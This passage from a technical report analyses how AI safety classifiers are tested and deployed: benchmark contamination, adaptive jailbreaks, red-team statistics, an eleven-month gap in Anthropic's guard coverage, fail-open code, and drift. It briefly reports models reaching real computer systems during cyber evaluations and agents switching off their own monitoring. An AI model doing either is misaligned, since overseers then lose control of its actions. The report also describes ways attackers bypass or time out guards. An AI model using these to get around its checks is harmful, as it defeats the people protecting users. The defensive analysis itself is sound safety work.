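The likely cause is that the probes had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label everything in a company email archive correctly from its style alone. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. However, collections that mixed both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps, so single-label collections can't be the whole explanation.

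The size of the drop depends on the measure. A different probe scores each left-out collection, and pooling scores from different probes can put pairs in the wrong order even if each probe works well alone. Accuracy on individual collections avoids that problem, and it still fell by 1 to 25 points on the six collections for which Fomin could compare the two tests. Reweighting the data and other standard corrections didn't close the gap, so a team in this position should quote the lower figure.

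Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a much larger drop for a guard that anyone can download. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data.

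Sampling error and the mix of prompts could explain only a small part of the 57-point drop. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Harmless prompts made up about 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, which could raise the public score of a guard that rarely blocks anything. But even if Qwen3Guard judged every harmless prompt correctly, this difference would explain only about 5 points.

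Difficulty is harder to rule out, because Young wrote many of the new prompts to resemble legitimate professional requests, which probably made them harder as well as unfamiliar. A tester could separate the two effects by writing new but blunt prompts. If the guard did well on those, memorisation of test questions would be a less convincing explanation.

Young proposes judging guards mainly by how well they generalise. One guard's score fell by only 6.5 points on the new prompts. But a small drop is not enough by itself, because a guard that does equally badly on both sets of prompts shows no drop.

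### Attackers who respond to the guard

Even a test with new prompts can overstate how well a guard works if nobody revises the prompts after seeing how the guard responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence and spent considerable resources on it, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

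*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for several defences. They did well on 420 fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. That figure is the highest rate among several attacks, and it comes from 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. It therefore doesn't mean that half of all cases are at risk, but it does mean that a low success rate for the fixed attacks couldn't rule out serious weaknesses.

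*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains why even careful developers can get a misleadingly good score. They design a defence with a set of handwritten attacks in mind, then evaluate it on the same kind of attack.

### Reading the red-team counts

The four generations of Constitutional Classifiers offer a rare comparison of guards under human attack. Cunningham and colleagues hired red-teamers through a bounty programme and gave them eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious vulnerability when one attack got answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The first system was their own version of the 2025 design.

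| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Expected at the first system's rate | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | | |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 10.6 | 5% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.7 | 12% |

The first three columns come from Cunningham and colleagues, who rank the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand queries. On that measure the final system is the best, at 0.005 compared with 0.019 for the first. But it also received the fewest queries. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If they turn up independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is

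$$P(k\le 1)=e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 0.12$$

A guard no better than the first would do this well about 12% of the time, so the count alone doesn't establish that the final system is an improvement. The first system's rate is an estimate from 13 events, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the 12% to about 15%. A 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate runs from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the first system's rate.

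The evidence that the final system beats the cascade is even weaker. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities, with a 48% chance of producing one or none.

The exchange classifier's halved rate is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it is based on only two vulnerabilities. Pooling the three later systems, which all read the response alongside the prompt, gives a larger sample. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, whereas the first system's rate would imply 18.6. If they were no better than the first system, the chance of a result that low would be about 4%, allowing for uncertainty in the first system's rate. This is fair evidence that the later systems are better as a group, but it doesn't show which change made the difference.

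All these percentages depend on queries being independent, which they aren't. A red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, and a good idea may produce several reports. Suppose the first system's 13 vulnerabilities came from only four separate ideas. Then we would expect 198,000 queries to produce 1.1 successful ideas, with a 68% chance of one or none. The 12% is therefore probably too low, but the paper doesn't report how many separate ideas there were, so we can't tell by how much.

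Another difficulty is that the query count depends on the guard under test. The researchers counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined the programme for free access to the model. This filter is sensible, but a guard that refuses more often puts more users above 5%, which increases the number of queries counted and lowers the apparent rate of vulnerabilities.

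The programme also changed for the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. They raised the maximum reward, for attacks that worked on every question, to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer. Better guidance should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, while lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions. The counts don't show which effect was larger.

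Discovery times are also inconclusive. The final system had the highest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours, but that was its only discovery. A system with 13 discoveries has 13 chances to produce a short time. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing, so they prefer the rate.

**Universal jailbreaks.** The paper's main result is that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning an attack that gets answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Elsewhere the paper calls a strategy universal if it works on a majority of the target questions. The one serious vulnerability in the final system worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to meet the broader definition.

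The cascade had also passed the stricter test, since no one in the bounty programme found an attack that got all eight questions answered. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate for the people who took part but did not hold for all attackers. The final system's clean result comes from the same kind of programme. The experts' success against the cascade doesn't prove that they could beat the final system, but it is a good reason to have them test it.

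### Thresholds set on someone else's traffic

Comparing two guards' misses is fair only if they are equally strict, because either one could catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their classifiers' thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Each of the first two systems would flag 0.1% of the collection, as would the cascade's second stage if it ran alone.

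On Anthropic's own traffic, the first system refused 0.073% of queries, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the cascade 0.036% and the final system 0.050%. The refusal rates of two systems with the same flag rate on WildChat therefore differed by a factor of nearly two in production.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a guard flags 4% of chemistry questions and 0.02% of everything else. If 2% of the public conversations concern chemistry, its overall flag rate there is

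$$0.02\times4\%+0.98\times0.02\%\approx0.10\%$$

If only 0.5% of the company's own traffic concerns chemistry, the error rate falls to 0.04%, even though the guard and its threshold are the same. Another guard that makes fewer errors on chemistry and more on other subjects could have the same error rate on the public conversations but a higher rate in production.

A single overall rate can also hide which users are wrongly blocked most often. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and their other classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did. An operator who serves chemists would want to know that before choosing a classifier.

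In production, the final system flagged about 39% more traffic than the cascade did, so its lower vulnerability rate in the red-team results might come partly from greater strictness instead of better judgement. But the production rates come from different models and periods, so differences between users may explain part of the gap.

The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 classifiers. The drop is about 32% when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design, which had a rate of 0.073%. Both figures are correct, but the larger one combines the effect of the new design with that of whatever else had already reduced the rate.

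An operator can avoid most of this by setting the threshold on a recent sample of its own traffic. The sample has to be large because the threshold depends on the few exchanges that score highest. At a flag rate of 0.1%, only ten exchanges in a sample of 10,000 score above the threshold, and the true flag rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. In a sample of a million, a thousand score above it, and the uncertainty shrinks to about 6% of the rate in either direction.

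### Tuning on the test set

A test set stops being a fair test once developers use it to make choices. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a guard, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and tries them all on the same 5,000 attacks. Some will score better than others by chance, and if their errors are independent, the best will appear to miss about 1.6% on average. The team picks that version and reports 1.6%, although its true miss rate is still 2%.

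Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers by combining each pair's scores in a weighted average. They chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks in the test set, then reported how well each pair did on that same set, so every pair's result is somewhat better than it would be on new data.

In this case the damage appears small. For the best pair, a probe with a small classifier, equal weights did nearly as well as the chosen ones. Equal weights are the obvious choice before anyone has seen any data, so their result owes little to tuning. The pair also did substantially better than the probe or the classifier alone. A team can avoid the doubt by choosing weights and thresholds on one set of attacks and testing on another that nobody looks at until the choices are final.

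Reusing a test set has the same effect more slowly. If developers check the test score after every change and keep the changes that raise it, they are tuning on the test set, even if they choose the changes by hand. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and recommend regular human red-teaming as well.

### What a month of shadow deployment measured

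From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the system flagged 0.05% of that traffic. This test avoided the weakness of the WildChat calibration because the traffic came from the product's real users. Anthropic learned from it roughly how many requests the guard would stop and how much computing it would need.

The 0.05% flag rate didn't show Anthropic how many harmful exchanges the guard missed. A guard that caught nothing harmful and wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges would have had the same flag rate. So would a perfect guard, if 0.05% of the traffic was harmful.

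Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused. The announcement is probably close to the truth because harmful queries are rare, but the trial didn't separate them from harmless ones. Human reviewers could do this for the flagged exchanges, but their review wouldn't reveal misses, which are all among the 99.95% of queries that the guard passed.

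A shadow deployment also doesn't capture how people react to being blocked, because the guard blocks nobody. Once the guard starts enforcing its decisions, frustrated users may repeat or rephrase harmless questions and raise the flag rate, while attackers can start learning what gets through.

Finding misses in live traffic requires examining exchanges that the guard passed. If misses are as rare as one in a million, random sampling will find almost none, but a second monitor can narrow the search.

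*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper reports that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that those methods missed cases, which their own flags could not have shown.

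The 78% is not a catch rate for all harmful conversations, because the stronger classifier makes mistakes too. If two monitors' errors are independent, an operator can estimate how many harmful exchanges both missed from how many both caught. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 harmful exchanges flagged by the guard and 50 flagged by a second monitor, with 30 flagged by both. The guard caught 30 of the second monitor's 50, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all harmful exchanges, there were about 67 in total. The two monitors found 60 between them, so both missed about seven. If the monitors tend to miss the same exchanges, as real guards often do, the true number is higher.

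## Integration faults: when a sound guard does not run where it should

All the tests in the previous section start by sending input to the guard. In a live product, other software has to do that, and it may send the guard nothing, send it only part of the exchange, or ignore its verdict. An integration fault is a defect like these in the connection between the guard and the system around it. Testing the guard alone will never reveal the fault, because the guard itself may work perfectly.

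Engineers can locate such a fault by submitting a missed exchange directly to the guard, with the same version and threshold as in production. If the guard flags it, the fault is in the integration. They have to submit what the user originally sent, because the application may have cut off the harmful part before the text reached the guard. If they copy the shortened text from the guard's log, the guard will pass it again and they will wrongly blame the classifier.

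### Eleven months on the human-feedback platforms

Anthropic uses contractors, hired through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, it released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, those classifiers did not cover any traffic on the platforms the contractors used. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

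The cause was a flag, a setting attached to each request, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The contractors' traffic carried this flag, as thezvi (2026) also notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The flag turned off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no alert reached a reviewer. The raw transcripts were the only remaining evidence.

Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes a request that the biology classifier blocked on a route where it did run. The request was for help with a grant application to study the chikungunya virus at a military institute. The research could have helped develop vaccines or made the virus more dangerous. If a contractor had sent the same request through a feedback platform during the gap, the classifier would not have blocked it and nobody would have been alerted.

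Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan to vet the trustworthiness of partners who would have weaker safeguards, as a "compensating control" for the missing protection. On the feedback platforms, the classifiers were off and this control was weak. The vendors did the vetting, and many of them could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The models' trained refusals presumably still applied.

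In January 2026, eight months into the gap, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described the classifiers as a second line of defence, needed because people can jailbreak models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes him as saying they cost close to 5% of the expense of running some models. Anthropic was willing to pay for the classifiers, so the gap doesn't look like a decision to save money. In February the company published its first risk report, which didn't treat the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk.

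Anthropic discovered the gap some time after that report, according to Clubic. The Next Web doesn't explain how. An outside tip in April led to the discovery of a separate incident on the same platforms, described below. The company said it had fixed the problem, according to an article on Webull, a trading platform. The press accounts don't describe the technical fix. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

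### What the later review could establish

Anthropic had the raw transcripts, so it could afterwards use another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message the users had sent during the gap for harmful biological content. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

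This is reasonable evidence against widespread, obvious misuse. It is weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person, because a malicious actor could have gained access just by working as a red-teamer, according to The Next Web. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious one would be hard to tell apart from colleagues. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. Even if 35 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 5% of the time.

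The review also depended on Sonnet's miss rate. Sonnet searched the users' messages, so it could have missed a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. It also seems to have applied a stricter standard than a blocking classifier would. In the shadow deployment described earlier, Anthropic's newest guard flagged 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, it would flag about 66,500 of 133 million exchanges. The comparison is rough because a transcript can contain many exchanges, and contractors use a model differently from customers.

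Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi doubts that short conversations are so reassuring, since someone who needs help with only one obstacle might get it in a single exchange. Outside reviewers haven't settled the question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the report.

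Anthropic also concluded from the discovery that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. That seems right, since the fault had lasted eleven months without a complaint or an alert.

### How much an uncovered route costs

Suppose a guard catches 99% of the harmful exchanges it examines and runs on 97% of traffic. If harm is spread evenly, it catches

$$0.97\times0.99\approx96\%$$

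of all harmful exchanges. If half the harmful traffic takes the uncovered route instead, it catches only

$$0.50\times0.99=49.5\%$$

If a share $u$ of harmful exchanges takes uncovered routes and the guard catches a share $d$ of the rest, the overall catch rate is $(1-u)d$. An operator can easily measure the share of all traffic on uncovered routes, but it is a good estimate of $u$ only if harmful exchanges are about as common on those routes as on covered ones.

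| Share of harmful exchanges on uncovered routes | Overall catch rate, guard catches 99% | Overall catch rate, guard catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 49.95% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 9.99% |

The last column shows a guard that misses a tenth as much harm, an improvement that might take months of work. When half the harm bypasses the guard, that improvement raises the share of harm caught by less than half a percentage point. Putting the original guard on the unguarded route would raise it by 49.5 points.

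For 3% of traffic to contain half the harm, harmful exchanges would have to be about 32 times as common there as elsewhere. That would be surprising among ordinary users, but not among people who are looking for a way in and telling one another what works. Similarly, thezvi thinks that when someone reportedly gets past Anthropic's classifiers, there is a good chance they went around them instead of getting through them with a jailbreak.

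None of this affects the miss rate measured on covered traffic, which stays at 1%. In its 2025 report on these safeguards, Anthropic promised to monitor continually whether they remained sufficient. Such monitoring can't reveal an uncovered route if it relies on the guard's own records.

### When the guard and the model receive different text

A guard can run on every route and still miss part of what the model reads, for example because its input is truncated. Suppose a model accepts 200,000 tokens and its guard accepts 8,000. A developer who wants to avoid errors adds code that cuts the guard's copy to fit. If a user then attaches a long document with a harmful passage near the end, only the model will receive that passage. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* examined a guard with a similar limit in its own encoder, where a test of the guard could find it. Here the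 application truncates the input, so testing the guard alone on long documents might not reveal the problem. The application can avoid this by splitting the document into pieces the guard can read, or by treating an oversized input as unchecked.

Software also converts text several times before it reaches a model. It may extract the text from a file, standardise its characters, remove formatting or insert it into a template. If the guard's copy goes through different steps, the two copies can differ in ways nobody intended. Suppose a company's assistant summarises web pages. The application sends the model the whole page, but it sends the guard a version without the collapsed sections because it reuses a converter written for the search index. The guard judges its copy correctly, but the model also reads the collapsed sections, which the guard never checked.

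The safest place for the check is after the last conversion, immediately before the model. However, the guard may have been trained on ordinary messages and could raise more false alarms on text surrounded by the application's own instructions, so the team should test it on text in that final form. Software can also compute a short fingerprint of the text the guard checks and of the text the model receives, and raise an alarm if the two differ. If the guard needs a different format, the fingerprints won't match, but comparing the lengths of the texts will at least catch severe truncation.

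Tool results create another gap. When an assistant searches the web or opens a file, the result becomes part of the model's input, often long after the user's message has passed the check. If an agent receives one instruction and then makes 30 tool calls, the model processes 31 new pieces of text, but a guard attached only to the chat box checks just the first. The agent's actions can also go unchecked if the application examines only the final answer.

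In one example of this problem, Anthropic found in 2026 that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had run these evaluations without its usual cyber safeguards so that it could measure the models' abilities. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It has since added a classifier that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

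### A wrong setting in one place

Large services run in several regions, and many are also available through other companies' clouds. Each deployment may have its own configuration, so an engineer can update the guard in most of them and miss one. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic listed consistency across platforms as a problem that needed more research.

Combined totals can easily hide a guard that is misconfigured in one region. Suppose ten regions each handle 100,000 exchanges a day, and the guard should flag 0.05% of them, or 50 per region. One region has the wrong threshold and flags only five. The total falls from 500 to 455, a 9% drop that could be mistaken for normal daily variation, while that region's own count falls by 90%.

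Running the wrong version of a guard can also leave the number of flags unchanged. If one region still runs Llama Guard 2 while the others run Llama Guard 4, in which the code S5 means something else, that region's S5 flags may go to the wrong reviewers. Each log entry should therefore record the verdict along with the guard's version, its threshold and the policy version. A similar mismatch, which is a form of drift, arises when a new model version replaces the one a guard was built for.

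### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes the guard returns no verdict, for example because its server is down or it exceeds the application's time limit. The system fails open if it then lets the exchange continue, and fails closed if it stops the exchange.

Developers can make this choice without noticing. One writes a few lines that catch any error from the guard and continue, so that a crash in the guard doesn't crash the product. The system now fails open on every timeout, and does so quietly because the code handles each error as planned.

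An application also has to handle verdicts it can't read. Meta's Llama Guard is supposed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", but some guards produce unreadable output on long texts, as WildGuard did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. An application that blocks only when it reads "unsafe" will let those exchanges through. Searching the output for "safe" is worse, because "unsafe" contains "safe" and the application will pass everything the guard flags.

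The service from the beginning of the report handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 20 of them harmful. If the guard gives no verdict on 0.1% of exchanges and the system fails closed, it stops about 1,000 exchanges a day for lack of a verdict. Nearly all of these are harmless, and they outnumber the 500 or so that the guard blocks by mistake. If the system fails open, and harmful exchanges are as likely as others to get no verdict, about one harmful exchange gets through this way every 50 days, while the guard misses about one a day through ordinary error.

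The case for failing open on those figures assumes that missing verdicts occur at random. But timeouts are more likely on long or complicated inputs, and people who learn that the system fails open may try to make the guard time out or wait for an outage. If a quarter of the harmful exchanges received no verdict, five a day would get through for that reason alone.

Failing closed also makes the whole service depend on the guard. If the model is available a share $A_m$ of the time and the guard a share $A_g$, and their outages are independent, the service is available for

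$$A=A_m\times A_g$$

If both are available 99.9% of the time, their combined availability is 99.8%, which doubles the expected downtime from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. A standby copy of the guard would remove nearly all of the extra downtime if the copies failed independently, but it would not help when the same faulty update reaches both copies.

Whether a product should fail open or closed when its guard fails depends on what the product can do. An assistant that answers questions about canteen hours can reasonably fail open. An agent that can delete a database should fail closed, because reviewing the logs later cannot undo the deletion. The choice is harder for a hospital assistant, since blocking an answer about an overdose could do more harm than giving an unchecked one. The same product can fail open for some requests and closed for others, with the choice written into the policy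 instead of left to whoever handles the error.

The application also has intermediate options. It can retry the guard, use a smaller guard that runs on the same machine, or send the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does when its biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5. If the application does fail open, it should mark the exchange as unchecked and have the guard examine it later. The later check can't undo the answer, but it will show the operator how often the system failed open and what got through.

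### Who can switch the guard off

Some exemptions are deliberate. Anthropic reduces its cyber safeguards for evaluators and some early-access partners, because testers can't see what a model can do if safeguards block it. On the feedback platforms, however, an exemption meant for one group applied to another, and it disabled two protections at once. If the flag had stopped only the blocking, the classifiers would have kept producing alerts, and someone could have noticed the problem in the first week. An exemption from blocking should leave logging on. It should also have a named owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to justify it regularly.

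The software that receives requests should use a list it controls to decide which requests are exempt from the guard. If senders can mark their own requests as internal, anyone who learns how to do so can remove the guard. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had switched off monitoring during routine work, so a guarded system should have no control over its guard's settings.

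### Listing every route to the model

An operator can't check a route that nobody has listed. It is better to build the list by finding everything that can call the model, because asking which products use the guard will miss the routes that don't. Operators can find callers that no product team mentioned in billing records, network logs and the list of active access keys. The list should cover contractors' platforms, evaluations, internal tools and overnight jobs as well as the public product, and record the guard and any exemption for each.

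Access keys belong on the list because they can create routes that nobody planned. In the separate incident on Anthropic's feedback platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which was reachable for about two weeks with no blocking biology classifiers in place. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outsider, but then contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web.

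A security drive can also miss routes. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In one such environment, someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic found the resulting break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted it to investigate. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asks which periods, models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company can now affirm that the three incidents it found are the only ones. An operator that claims full coverage should be able to answer the same questions about its routes.

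### Sending test requests

A list of routes records where the operator believes the guard runs. To check it, the operator can send each route a message that the guard is certain to flag, then confirm that the message is blocked and logged. The message can be a harmless agreed phrase, like the test file that antivirus products have long recognised for the same purpose.

A phrase like that tests whether the application calls the guard and acts on its result, but it doesn't test the classifier or its threshold. To test those, the operator needs a few examples with known scores. One that normally scores just above the threshold should be blocked, and one that normally scores just below it should pass. If either result changes in one region, that region probably has the wrong version or setting.

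Each test has to take the same route as real traffic, with the same kind of account, software and flags. During the gap, a test through the public product would have shown Anthropic's classifiers working, while a test from a contractor's account would have failed on the first day. Placing the test content at the end of a long attachment checks for truncation, and placing it in a tool result checks whether the guard reads tool results. With 12 routes and four positions on each, hourly tests come to 1,152 requests a day, very few for a service that handles a million.

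Test requests quickly reveal a disconnected guard but are slow to reveal an intermittent fault. If the guard times out on 2% of requests, a 95% chance of hitting at least one timeout requires 149 tests, or about six days at one test an hour. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is closed, rather than rely on an earlier check that may be out of date.

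### Noticing when a guard goes silent

A disconnected guard produces no flags, and neither does a working guard on a route with no harmful traffic. The operator can tell them apart by counting all verdicts, including "harmless". The total should match the number of responses the model produced, and that number has to come from a separate source, such as the billing system. If the model produced 400,000 responses on a route yesterday and the guard recorded no verdicts, the operator can tell that something is wrong before a harmful exchange occurs. The same comparison also finds partial failures, such as a guard that times out on 2% of requests.

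Flag counts are a useful second alarm because a bad update can make a guard return "harmless" for everything. If a route normally averages $\mu$ flags in some period and they arrive independently, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\mu}$. Anthropic's feedback platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, which would have produced about 200 flags a day at a flag rate of 0.05%. Even at a hundredth of that rate, there would have been about two a day, and the chance of a week without any would have been about one in a million.

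The verdict count matters more on small routes, where flags are rare. At the 0.05% rate, a route with 200 exchanges a day would produce one flag every ten days on average, and even with the guard running, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in a month.

The same kind of alarm would help with filters that work on data instead of live traffic. In the August risk report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic disclosed that it had misconfigured a filter meant to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data. The filter failed to remove them for several model generations before anyone noticed. Planting a few transcripts and counting each day how many the filter removed would probably have exposed the fault before the first of those models finished training.

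## Drift: when the traffic or the guarded model changes

Drift is a change after release that makes a guard less accurate even though nobody has touched the guard. A guard that drifts suited its traffic at first, unlike one with a training gap, so an operator can look for the cause by retesting the system on labelled exchanges saved from the month of release. If the system still classifies those exchanges well but does badly on this month's, the traffic or the policy has changed. If it now misclassifies old exchanges that it used to get right, the change is inside the system, probably in the model whose activations the guard reads.

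### Four things that can change

Let $x$ be an exchange and $y$ its correct verdict, harmful or harmless.

What users ask can change, which shifts the mix of exchanges, $p(x)$, but not the correct verdict on any particular exchange. For example, an assistant built for students becomes popular with nurses, and the guard starts to receive questions about doses. Attackers also cause this kind of change, but deliberately. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who adopt coded language, switch targets and adapt to enforcement. The nurses' questions may or may not fall where the guard is weak, but attackers keep whatever wording gets through and drop the rest, so their traffic moves there.

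The rate of harm, $p(y)$, can change while harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same as before. Suppose that at the service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, the number of harmful ones rises from 20 to 200. The guard still misses 5% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. But it now lets through ten harmful exchanges a day instead of one, and the share of its flags that are correct rises from under 4% to about 28%. A threshold that was a sensible compromise at the old rate may be too lenient at the new one.

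The definition of harm can change, which changes the correct verdict for some exchanges and so shifts $p(y\mid x)$. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a clause that prohibits an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Two guards trained only on categories of harmful content had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for violations of this clause than for violations of the clauses they had trained on. An operator who adds such a clause after release introduces those misses immediately, even if the traffic stays the same.

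A probe learns which activation patterns accompany harm in one version of the guarded model, and an updated version may produce different activations for the same text. A text classifier reads only the words, so it doesn't have this problem, although it may have to judge answers written in a new style.

These changes often happen together. When a product launches in a new country, it may face new subjects, a different rate of abuse and new legal rules in the same week as a model update that improves how the model handles the local language.

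### Why accuracy can fall in silence

When a guard misses a harmful exchange, it records "harmless", the same label it gives to exchanges that are harmless. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until somebody supplies the true labels. In production, those labels may take days or weeks to arrive, or may never arrive.

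User feedback reveals false blocks much sooner than misses. A nurse whose question the guard wrongly blocks may complain the same day, but a person who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it. A team that responds only to complaints will therefore gradually make its guard more permissive.

Reading a random sample of traffic doesn't fix this, because harmful exchanges are too rare. If reviewers read 100 exchanges a day and 20 in a million were harmful, they would come across a harmful one about every 500 days.

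### An experiment with simulated drift

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) examines guards that read a model's internal representation. The researchers took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on news sites. They used two Qwen language models to convert each comment into an embedding, a vector of 896 or 1,024 numbers, which they scaled to length 1. They then trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it to a probability, to recognise the toxic comments. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, was between 0.85 and 0.90.

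The researchers then kept the classifier unchanged and altered the test embeddings by an amount $\sigma$ to simulate a model update. Below $\sigma=0.01$, the AUC fell by less than 5%. At $\sigma=0.028$, the AUC was 0.4975, no better than chance, and it stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 as $\sigma$ rose to 0.10.

Meanwhile, the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends on how far the weighted sum is from zero, and a disturbance can push the sum far onto the wrong side. An operator who watches average confidence could therefore see a modest dip while the classifier performs no better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that operators must retrain such classifiers at every model update.

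### Checking the size of the disturbance

Sahoo and colleagues simulated an update by adding random noise to the embeddings, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. They also list the true size of drift in production as an unknown. The result therefore depends on whether the simulated change was as small as they describe. They give $\sigma=0.02$ as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree.

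Their formula for the noise is

$$z_c=\text{Normalize}(z_0+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

which adds independent noise of size $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Over 896 coordinates these small amounts accumulate to a length of

$$\sigma\sqrt d=0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.60$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns a vector of length 1 by $\arctan(0.60)$, or about 31 degrees. A turn of 1 degree would need a $\sigma$ of about 0.0006. The stated figure would be right if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector, but the formula applies it to each coordinate.

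The noise is also large compared with the differences between comments, so it is not surprising that it harms a classifier. Each embedding has length 1, so a typical coordinate can't vary by more than about 0.033 from one comment to another, and noise of 0.02 is at least 60% of that.

The complete collapse is harder to explain. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the AUC is $\Phi(k)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $k$ measures how well the scores separate the two classes. Independent noise reduces $k$ gradually:

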